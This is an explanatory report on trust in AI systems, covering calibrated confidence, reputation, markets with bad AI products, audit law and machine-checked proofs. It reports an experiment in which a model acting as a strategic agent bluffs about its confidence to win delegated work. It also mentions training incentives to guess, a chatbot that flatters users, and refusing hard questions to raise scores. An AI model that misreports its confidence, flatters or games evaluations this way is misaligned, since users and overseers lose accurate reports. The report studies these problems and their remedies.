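No people took part in these experiments. Arghal and colleagues instead simulated users and calculated how much of the gain from a fully honest agent they would lose by relying on the model's reports. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of that gain. A user who knew how often the model bluffed and responded as well as possible would still lose about half, because 71% of the first user's loss comes from missing information, which scepticism cannot recover.

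The programmer's case shows why the difference is so small. Suppose only 10% of agents are honest and the strategic ones always bluff. If she believes every high report, she gains 1.2 per request from the easy requests but loses 0.4 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.44 from the bluffs, which leaves her 0.24 worse off than without the agent. If she is sceptical, she avoids that loss by doing all the work herself, but she still misses the 1.2 that an honest agent would have brought her.

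If half of the agents are honest, the user gains nothing by being sceptical. Acting on high reports brings her 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4 per request, and she cannot do better because she cannot tell a bluff from a truthful report. In the calculations with the model's measured reports, the share of the loss due to missing information also rose with trust, from 59% when users thought the agent had a 10% chance of being honest to 95% when they thought it had a 90% chance.

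A sceptic can do worse than a trusting user if she underestimates the agents' ability. When all agents are strategic, the trusting user is better off on average with them than without them if at least 64% are able. If more than 73% are able, she also does better than a sceptic who knows how often they bluff but underestimates how many are able, and so gives up on good agents too soon. If none of them are able, the trusting user loses more than five times as much as she could have gained from an honest agent.

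These totals assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, because the experiment measured only the first. They also assume a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and never delegates just to learn about the agent. Real people might do worse, but feedback and scoring rules could help them. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and colleagues in which 180 people received recommendations from an AI system and could pay to verify them. Feedback after each item and a scoring rule for the user together roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. A later section covers how people react after a confident answer turns out to be wrong.

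### When good advice looks like bad character

Reputation can also fail in the opposite direction, by making an honest expert too cautious. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a market where an expert's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade.

Their expert is a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the customer gains 2 from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. A good mechanic shares his customers' gains and losses, so he wants to do the right repair. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. New customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

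A run of new engines makes even a good mechanic look bad. Suppose customers would stay away for good after five in a row. A good mechanic has just replaced four, and the next car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains 2 and never works again. If he does a tune-up, he loses 3 but proves that he is not the type who replaces every engine. If customers always hire a mechanic once he has proved this, he then gains 2 from each of them. With δ again as the discount factor, the wrong repair pays if

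-3 + 2δ/(1 - δ) > 2, which means δ > 5/7.

If δ is simply the chance that another customer will come, this means an average of more than 3.5 customers, including the current one.

But customers can predict this. After four new engines in a row, they expect the mechanic to do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That would lose them 0.5 on average, so they stay away. Replacing a fourth engine would then end the mechanic's business, so he has the same reason to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier engine, back to the first, so nobody hires him, however rare bad mechanics are. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) gives this proof and a more general one. If customers do not always hire a mechanic they know to be good, some trade can survive, but a good mechanic's average payoff falls towards zero as he becomes more patient. By contrast, patience made the provider in the previous section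 more honest.

An honest AI system could have the same problem. If some coding assistants are known for making needless rewrites that increase the bill, an honest one might avoid a rewrite that the program really needs. Wolitzky describes a similar result for pure advice, from a two-round model by Morris. When advisers care much more about the second round, an adviser who shares the listener's aims avoids recommending what a biased adviser would, so first-round advice contains no information.

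Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that reputation can do harm in a market only if customers can stay away and anything the expert does to attract them risks looking like the behaviour of a bad expert. Letting customers see how earlier repairs turned out does not remove this harm unless the information is perfectly accurate.

The collapse can be prevented if enough mechanics do the right repair regardless of what it does to their reputation. With the payoffs above, customers always hire if at least a fifth of mechanics are like this. The honest agents in the Confidence Game are of this type by assumption, so the game cannot show an honest agent becoming too cautious. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can also be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. Somebody who uses the same assistant every day is closer to that case than a passing motorist.

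The evidence from people is also reassuring. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which reputation was seldom harmful, although it helped less than theory suggests. When participants' concern for their reputation conflicted with their concern for others, they usually acted on their concern for others. It is unclear whether AI systems would behave the same way. The model in the Confidence Game reported low confidence on only about 2% of easy tasks, but it was playing the role of a strategic agent that wanted to be hired.

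### Training models to state calibrated confidence

The coding agent bluffs because it gets its fee even when it fails. Paying it only for working features would not stop this, because bluffing on a hard request would still earn it 0.3 on average instead of nothing. Adding a penalty of more than about 0.43 for each failure would make the average payoff from bluffing negative, even in a single round. Developers can build a similar penalty into training, where they know the right answers.

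The usual method of training models to reason rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. A wrong guess then scores no worse than admitting ignorance, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this gives models an incentive to guess when uncertain. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will make a model overconfident, but does not measure this.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts this reward with proper scoring rules, formulas under which a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The average penalty for stating 0.9 is

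0.3 × (0.9 - 1)² + 0.7 × (0.9 - 0)² = 0.57.

Stating 0.3 reduces it to 0.21, the lowest possible value.

The Brier score alone does not penalize a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence in it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that fixes this by also rewarding correct answers. For example, the reward could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, its average reward is p - p(1 - p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of scoring rules.

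Other methods apply the same idea in different ways. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as in its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) scores the probabilities the model assigns to each confidence level it could state, and proves that the best score comes from always choosing the level closest to the model's actual chance of being correct. For clinical decisions, *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a betting game by Stangel and colleagues, in which confident right answers win the most and confident wrong answers lose the most. The proofs behind these methods describe a model that has learned its objective perfectly. They do not guarantee that a real model will reach that point in training, or that it will stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

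Better calibration also doesn't remove the motive to exaggerate. In the first experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model had exact information about its chances and still bluffed. They also cite earlier work showing that scoring rules can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. Suppose the coding agent can state any confidence, the programmer delegates at 0.7 or more, and the agent earns its fee of 1 but pays a penalty proportional to its Brier score. Raising its stated confidence from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 0.16 to its average Brier score, so it will exaggerate unless the penalty is more than 6.25 fees per point. For a request with a true chance of 0.65, stating 0.7 adds only 0.0025, so the penalty would have to be more than 400 fees per point. However, the programmer loses only 0.5 on average from this smaller exaggeration, compared with 4 from the larger one.

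All these training methods depend on checking whether an answer was right. Developers can check mathematics problems against an answer key and code against good tests, but checking an answer to the tenant's question about her lease is much harder. A model's calibration on such questions has to carry over from subjects where someone could score its answers. To test whether it does, the provider or an outside tester could ask lawyers to answer a sample of tenancy questions, score the model's answers against theirs, and compare the scores with the model's stated confidence.

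## Good and bad AI systems on sale: disclosure, audits and liability

If somebody scored chatbots on tenancy law, the tenant could choose one of the better ones. Without such scores she is like Akerlof's car buyer, who cannot tell the good cars on sale from the bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, 2026) built such a market in an experiment, with AI systems in place of cars. They varied the share of bad systems and how much users could find out about each one.

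### Ten systems, some of them lemons

The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks. They judged whether a skin lesion in a photograph was malignant, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and then learned whether the answer was right. They earned £2.50 plus £0.10 for every right answer, for an average total of £4.40.

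Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, only 15% of the time. (One passage in the paper reverses the second figure, but the results fit only this reading.) Lemons had been trained on poor data and failed on new cases. On an earlier test, all the good systems and a third of the lemons had scored about 90%, while the other lemons had scored about 65%. A low score therefore proved that a system was a lemon, but a true high score could still mislead. Benchmark results for real AI systems have the same weakness when the test resembles the training data more than the user's own questions.

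Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw the test scores (partial disclosure), or both the scores and the quality of the training data (full disclosure), which together identify every good system. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants knew that this number stayed the same but not what it was. A new set of ten systems appeared after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it. Each combination of disclosure level and number of lemons had 50 participants, except full disclosure, which was tested only with nine lemons and had 30 participants.

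Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table shows how often a decision should be right if a participant hands it to one of the most promising systems, picked at random.

| Lemons among the ten | Names only | Test scores | Scores and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

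With six lemons, for example, four good systems and two lemons have high scores, so a high-scoring system is right (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.15)/6 = 65% of the time. A participant who sees only names should hand decisions over if there are three lemons, and one who sees the scores should do so with either three or six.

### How lemons drive out good systems

If a share s of the systems are bad, a user who picks blindly is right with probability 0.9 - 0.75s. Once s exceeds 47%, she does better on her own, so she avoids even the good systems because she can't tell them from the bad ones.

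The market may fail well before that point if sellers can leave it. Suppose a travel website values each right decision about a hotel review at 30. Its staff are right 55% of the time, so their decisions are worth 16.5 per review on average. A good system's decisions are worth 27 and a lemon's 4.5. The website would therefore pay up to 10.5 per review for a system it knew to be good, but only 10.5 - 22.5s for one it picks blindly, where s is the share of lemons. Suppose also that a good system costs its provider 5 per review to run and a lemon costs 1.

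| Share of lemons | Most the website will pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.25 | All providers cover their costs |
| 30% | 3.75 | Good providers lose money and leave |
| 50% | Less than 0 | The website buys nothing |

At 30%, the good providers leave, only bad ones remain, and the website goes back to using its staff. Any share above about 24% starts this process, even though the website and a good provider could have shared a gain of 5.5 per review. The experiment kept prices and sellers fixed, so it tests only the users' side of this process.

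### What the participants did

People handed over fewer decisions when there were more lemons, but they adjusted too little. With three lemons they should have handed over nearly everything, and with nine they should have handed over nothing unless they had full disclosure. The first column of figures combines participants who saw only names with those who saw test scores, because the two groups did not differ significantly. The other columns show comparisons with participants who saw only names.

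| Lemons among the ten | Decisions handed over | Extra right answers in ten with test scores | Extra right answers in ten with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 1.2 | Not tested |
| 6 | 48% | 0.8 | Not tested |
| 9 | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) | 3.0 |

Participants also overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved over time, even though they got feedback after every decision.

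Partial disclosure helped people choose better systems. It did not make them hand over more decisions, even with nine lemons, when a high-scoring system was right only 34% of the time. Always picking a high scorer would cut the odds of getting a lemon by a factor of three, whatever the number of lemons. Participants did about that well with three lemons, and cut the odds by a factor of about 2.5 with six and 2.2 with nine. Erlei and colleagues emphasise this decline, but with nine lemons even someone who always picked a high scorer would have got three lemons for every good system.

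Under full disclosure, participants could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they used it for only 58% of decisions. They got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used it, which implies that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they made themselves. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as reasons. The effort of finding a good system may also have discouraged participants, because they had to move the mouse over a system to see its details, and only one in ten was good.

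The lemons in this experiment were unusually bad, answering yes-or-no questions correctly only 15% of the time, when a coin toss would be right half the time. If lemons were also right half the time, picking a system blindly would beat the participants' expected 55% unless more than about 88% of systems were lemons. Real users may therefore have less to fear from a few bad systems than this experiment suggests, at least when the stakes are similar.

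### The regulator as a second trustee

The scores in the experiment were honest because the experimenters supplied them, but real sellers choose what to publish. As Erlei and colleagues note, they often publish selectively or hide bad news in complicated disclosures. In theory, letting sellers choose need not matter if buyers can verify quality and disclosure is free. The best seller publishes its score, the second best then publishes so that buyers don't mistake it for a worse one, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

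Compulsory disclosure has had mixed results elsewhere. Restaurants improved their hygiene when diners could easily see their grades. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices, but they also led providers to select patients by risk. An AI provider could respond in a similar way by training its chatbot to refuse hard questions, which would raise its score without improving its answers.

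A third party could check the quality, but the user then has to trust that party too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with three populations. Users adopt an AI system or don't, creators make it safe or cut corners, and regulators enforce the rules or save money by not enforcing them. A regulator may be a for-profit audit firm. As in the evolutionary models of checking, players copy whoever in their own population earns more.

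In the main simulations, creators and regulators each get 4 when a user adopts. Safety costs the creator 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. Punishing an unsafe creator takes 1.5 from the creator and costs the regulator another 0.5. The payoffs when users adopt are:

| Creator | Regulator | Creator's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 3.5 | 4 |
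| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4 | 4 |

The regulator's funding depends only on adoption, so it always earns more by not enforcing. Creators then have no reason to pay for safety. A larger fine makes no difference because the regulator doesn't impose it, unlike the fixed penalty in *Trust or Check?*, which unsafe providers paid automatically. Users adopt only if even an unsafe system benefits them.

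One remedy Alalawi and colleagues examine is for a government to reward regulators who catch unsafe creators. This restores some enforcement if the reward is large enough and unsafe systems are not too harmful. But when all creators are safe, regulators have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing. Creators then start to build unsafe systems again, and the cycle repeats.

The other remedy is for users to check the regulator's record and adopt only if it is good. A regulator that doesn't enforce then gets 0 instead of 4, while one that enforces still gets 3.5 if the creator is safe. In the simulations, this led to safe systems, enforcement and full adoption, even when unsafe systems harmed users. It failed when enforcing reduced the regulator's payoff by 5, more than the 4 it gains from adoption. Adoption then fell even where unsafe systems were still of some use, because users were waiting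 for regulators to enforce at a net loss.

This version assumes that every user who adopts looks at the regulator's record, so it leaves out the users who adopt blindly, who caused trouble in the models of checking. But a few careful users may be enough to make enforcement worthwhile for the regulator. Suppose creators are safe, a share c of users look at the record, and the rest adopt blindly. The regulator then earns 3.5 by enforcing and 4(1 - c) by not enforcing, so it does better by enforcing if more than one user in eight is careful.

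The assumption that the record is accurate and free is harder to justify. An auditor is a second trustee, because the user relies on a report she can't check and the auditor can either do thorough work or cut corners. If the developer pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to please the developer. To help users judge evaluators, Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators register their tests in advance and that governments keep a register of models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system.

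### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

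These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they comply with it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits compare companies with their own standards, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations and heavy influence from industry.

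The law gives the tenant very little information about her chatbot. It defines catastrophic risks as mass casualties or large-scale property damage, for example from weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer could therefore comply even if its chatbot couldn't answer any question about tenancy law correctly.

Even for catastrophic risks, outsiders may find it hard to judge the auditor, because the developer can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer publishes a summary and the redacted report, explaining the redactions where possible, and sends the redacted version to the state. The developer must keep a copy of the full report, but DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to it.

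The law requires the auditor to be independent and experienced and to have access to the necessary material. But the developer chooses the auditor, so a strict one risks losing its client. An auditor that is too lax might lose its reputation, but only if somebody discovers what it missed. With catastrophic risks, that may not happen until after a disaster, so the prospect of future business does little to keep the auditor careful before then.

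The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, the penalty has to exceed the cost of safety, but a large developer could well save more than $1 million by neglecting its framework.

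A draft federal bill would address auditors' incentives more directly by having the government license and oversee the organisations that perform audits. The idea behind California's AB 1405 is a public registry of auditors. Such a registry would be most useful to people who base their trust on an auditor's record if it also showed what each auditor had missed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who is there all year can see more than one who visits annually. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay has a reason not to offend it, and a company that broke its pledge would risk its reputation rather than a fine.

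### Published rules for a model's behaviour

Companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Users can learn from these what the provider claims to want. If the chatbot flatters the tenant and the provider has published a rule against flattery, she knows this is a fault and not the intended design.

The documents describe what the provider intended, but she still doesn't know whether the training succeeded or how often the chatbot gets tenancy law right, and her risk depends on this hidden quality too. She also has only the company's word for its intentions, whereas Erlei guaranteed that the objectives his buyers saw were accurate.

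A published rule is still better than none, because outsiders can test whether the model follows it. If a chatbot approves ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin only when she says she hopes to take it, it has probably broken the provider's rule against flattery, and the provider can't easily defend this as a design choice. But these tests find only the problems that testers look for, and the provider may replace the model soon afterwards. The Illinois audits are unlikely to fill this gap, because they concern frameworks for catastrophic risk.

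### A promise to pay for mistakes

A provider can also back its claims with money. Suppose it promises to pay the tenant 6, her whole loss, if the chatbot's answer turns out to be wrong. As before, the provider earns 3 from her, or 2 if it does the work properly. Assume a careful provider's answers are wrong 10% of the time and a careless provider's 85% of the time, the same rates as for the good systems and lemons in the experiment.

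| | Careful provider | Careless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without the promise | 2 | 3 |
| Average payout | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Profit with the promise | 1.4 | -2.1 |

The careless provider can't afford to make the same promise, so the tenant can tell from the promise which provider is careful before anything goes wrong. Economists call such a promise a signal. The liability rule in Erlei's experiments did not work as a signal, because it forced every expert to solve the problem.

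A law can make every provider liable. In the European Union, software producers become strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for defective products from December 2026. Such a rule costs careless providers more, though it doesn't show buyers which providers are careful.

Bauer (2026) argues in *Three Ceilings* that voluntary promises to pay for failures are becoming more important in professional services. A thorough legal memo used to be evidence of competence because it was expensive to write, especially for an incompetent firm. Now that anybody can produce a convincing memo with AI for almost nothing, clients need another signal, and a promise to pay is still expensive for firms that fail often. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the figures in his working paper are partly assumptions rather than estimates from actual contracts.

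### Proof, solvency and penalty rules

The client can collect only if she can prove that the work was bad. If she loses v and can prove it with probability θ, the promised payment must be at least v/θ to cover her loss on average. For a legal matter worth 500,000 and a probability of 0.8, that is 625,000.

A firm can't credibly promise to pay more than its insurance and capital can cover, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise far above the actual loss. Bauer estimates that courts will enforce promises of up to about 1 times the loss in the United States, 1.5 times in Austria, 3 times in England and 10 times in Germany. The English figure is the middle of a wide range, and the German one applies only to individually negotiated contracts between businesses. Small contracts usually reach the legal limit first, while large ones usually reach the financial limit first.

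Bauer expects both the financial limit and the chance of proof to fall. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from their policies in January 2026. He assumes that a firm with 5 million in cover could promise only 15% of that, or 750,000, from its own capital.

The chance of proof falls if the expert who reviews the disputed work uses an AI model similar to the one that produced it, because both may miss the same mistake. Bauer cites a study of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. He uses this figure as a rough measure of the proportion of errors that models share. If the reviewer overlooks 40% of these shared errors, the chance of proof falls to 0.8 × (1 - 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.61, and the necessary promise rises to about 822,000. The table shows whether the firm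 can make a sufficient promise.

| Reviewer and insurance | Promise needed | United States | Austria | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model, insured | 625,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent model, not insured | 625,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar model, insured | 822,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Similar model, not insured | 822,000 | No | No | No | No |

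Bauer repeats this calculation for six types of work, including audits, software projects and radiology, in the same four countries. With a similar reviewer, firms could make a sufficient promise in 12 of the 24 cases if insurance pays out, and in 4 if it doesn't. These results are sensitive to his assumptions. For example, if firms could promise 25% of their former cover instead of 15%, they could make a sufficient promise in 10 cases rather than 4 when insurance doesn't pay out.

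The 60% also includes agreement by chance, which Bauer says would occur about a third of the time when two models are both wrong. Without it, the shared part is nearer 40%, and the promise needed in the example falls to about 744,000. That is just below 750,000, so the uninsured firm could again make the promise everywhere except in the United States.

The insurance shock may also be smaller than it looks. The standard exclusions from January 2026 apply to general liability policies, but professional firms rely mainly on professional indemnity cover. At least one large insurer has an exclusion for professional policies, though insurers decide case by case whether to apply such terms. Bauer describes his result as an upper bound. Specialist AI cover has also appeared, with limits of roughly $10 million to $25 million per risk.

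A more basic objection is that a promise need not cover the whole loss to be a useful signal. Suppose the tenant can prove only 80% of bad answers, and a court will enforce a payment of at most 6. The careless provider would still pay 4.08 on average to earn 3, so it won't make the promise. The signal fails only if the tenant can prove less than about 59% of bad answers. Bauer argues that clients won't pay extra for competence without full compensation, but they have good reason to do so if they can infer from a partial promise that a firm rarely fails. His conditions therefore seem too strict, particularly for the United States, where they rule out every promise.

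His point about similar models is harder to dismiss. Better records of how a firm produced its work won't help if the reviewer's model misses the same errors, so he recommends requiring reviewers to use a model with different weights, training data and provider. The tenant should also be cautious about checking one chatbot's answer with another, because similar models may make the same mistake. If both wrongly tell her to stay, even a generous promise won't help her, since she never learns that she has a claim.

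Bauer exempts work that a mechanical procedure can check, such as a program that must compile or a formal proof that must be valid. These procedures don't rely on a language model's judgement, so they don't share the model's blind spots.

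## Mathematical results published with machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an AI model it had not released. A computer can check proofs of some of the results step by step, so readers don't have to trust the model or the company. Most readers cannot verify the other results and would have to take them on trust.

### What OpenAI released

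OpenAI's 722 manuscripts form 372 families, each built around a main result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis among the claims.

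Accounts differ on how many of OpenAI's mathematical results have a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts it at about 42% of the main results, citing OpenAI's repository. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs after the release. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

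OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two. The problems were found after publication. OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while other reports credit outside experts.

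Mathematicians have so far offered more predictions about the results without formal proofs than completed checks of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Kevin Buzzard, a formal-proof expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

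The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has spared him technical difficulties in his own work. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim doubts anybody understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

Another October claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which would follow from the full Riemann hypothesis. 72news.ru reports that researchers in November verified a proof of the full hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had obtained with the company's model Claude. If that proof is correct, the October claim is true even if the October manuscript contains a mistake.

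### What a Lean check establishes

A formal proof goes through four steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions of every object in it.
2. The author writes the proof as Lean code.
3. Lean expands the code into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result.
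4. Lean can then list the axioms on which the proof depends.

To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel replaces each number with its definition as a successor of 0, applies the definition of addition and finds the same expression on both sides. A research proof may need millions of such steps, and the kernel rejects it if any step fails, however fluent the accompanying explanation is.

If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A reader still has to trust the axioms, the kernel, the definitions and the translation of the theorem into Lean.

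The axioms are usually the easiest part to check. Most Lean proofs use the same standard three, and any other, such as one that assumes the conclusion, would appear in the proof's list of axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but a second program can repeat the check. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that a proof Anthropic published in November 2026 passed three independently written checkers.

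These checks protect readers only if somebody carries them out. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists three checks for outsiders: compiling the Lean code on a clean machine, auditing its imports and axioms, and confirming that the formal statements match the official problem. Twelve days after the announcement, the essay's author had found no report that anybody had done all three.

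### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The Erdős–Straus conjecture from 1948 says that, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x, 1/y and 1/z, with positive whole numbers x, y and z. For n = 5, for example,

4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, that for every whole number n above 1 the fraction 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive whole numbers x, y and z, has remained unproved for decades, but a careless translation into Lean makes it trivial. If the author declares all the numbers to be natural numbers, Lean's division drops the remainder, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. For any n above 4, choosing 2 for x, y and z then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the cases 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, would rightly accept this one, but the statement it proves is not about fractions. To state the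 real conjecture, the author has to tell Lean to divide the numbers as fractions.

A conjecture can be mistranslated into formal language without anyone being dishonest. The maintainers of a public library of conjectures written in Lean encourage users to report and fix wrong translations, according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*.

Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents wrote some 13 million lines of code when the company formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A statement about fluid flow is harder to judge, because the reader also has to know whether its definitions of velocity and pressure are right.

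A paper can be unsound even if its theorem is true and has a correct Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a deliberately wrong proof of the true theorem that x³ - x² - x + 1 is never negative when x is at least -1. Their proof factorises the expression as (x - 1)(x + 1)², which gives -1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn this argument into a Lean proof. It found the correct factors, (x - 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was right.

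Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's lemma, but they do not claim the lemma is false. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

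A mathematician who needs only the main theorem can therefore rely on the Lean proof, if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. If she wants to use the lemma in her own work, she has to check it herself or use the weaker version. Authors can at least warn her when the Lean proof differs from the written one. The proof supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) says that its Lean proof follows the written argument at some steps and differs at others.

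### One check for every reader

In the tenant's game, the provider would do the work if the tenant could see its choice before making her own. A formal proof puts the reader in nearly the same position, because she can run the checker before she relies on the theorem. A producer with a false proof therefore gains nothing by publishing it, and its honesty no longer matters for the part that the kernel checks. Even if a model bluffs about its confidence, like the one in the Confidence Game, the kernel still rejects a false step.

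Formalising a proof can also reduce the total time spent checking it. Suppose a specialist needs 200 hours to check a long proof by hand, while formalising it takes 1,000 hours. Once it is formalised, each reader needs two hours to read the formal statement and run the checker. With six or more readers, this takes less time in total than having each of them check the proof by hand. For a hundred readers, the total falls from 20,000 hours to 1,200.

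Each reader would still prefer somebody else to spend the 1,000 hours. Readers can leave that work to the producer because anyone can rerun the check. Unlike a paid auditor's verdict, the kernel's result doesn't depend on who paid for the proof.

AI has also made formalisation much faster. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and a second model then formalised the proof in 17 hours, according to OpenAI figures cited in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days in September, and by November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. The models of checking described earlier suggest that producers do more good work when checks take little effort.

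Comparing the formal statement with the theorem in words still takes human judgement, and one expert's approval helps other readers only if they trust the expert. But the statement is short and public, so a mistake in it is easier to find than one in hundreds of pages of argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithfully translating whole mathematical texts is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This is a worst-case result, and a specialist can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

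### The manuscripts without formal proofs

OpenAI published a smaller batch of ten results on 1 August 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument. In October, OpenAI released checked and unchecked results together. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have announced the ones with Lean proofs first.

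Grouping formally proved results with unchecked ones can make the unchecked ones look safer than they are. Suppose that 10% of all the main results are wrong, but none of the 42% with a formal proof are. Then about 17% of the other 58% are wrong. A mathematician who would save two months by using a true result, but lose a year by building on a false one, should use a result only if it has at least a 12/(12 + 2), or about 0.86, probability of being true. She should therefore use a formally proved result but not an unchecked one, which has a 0.83 probability of being true. The 10% is invented, and the three withdrawals show only that the actual share is above zero.

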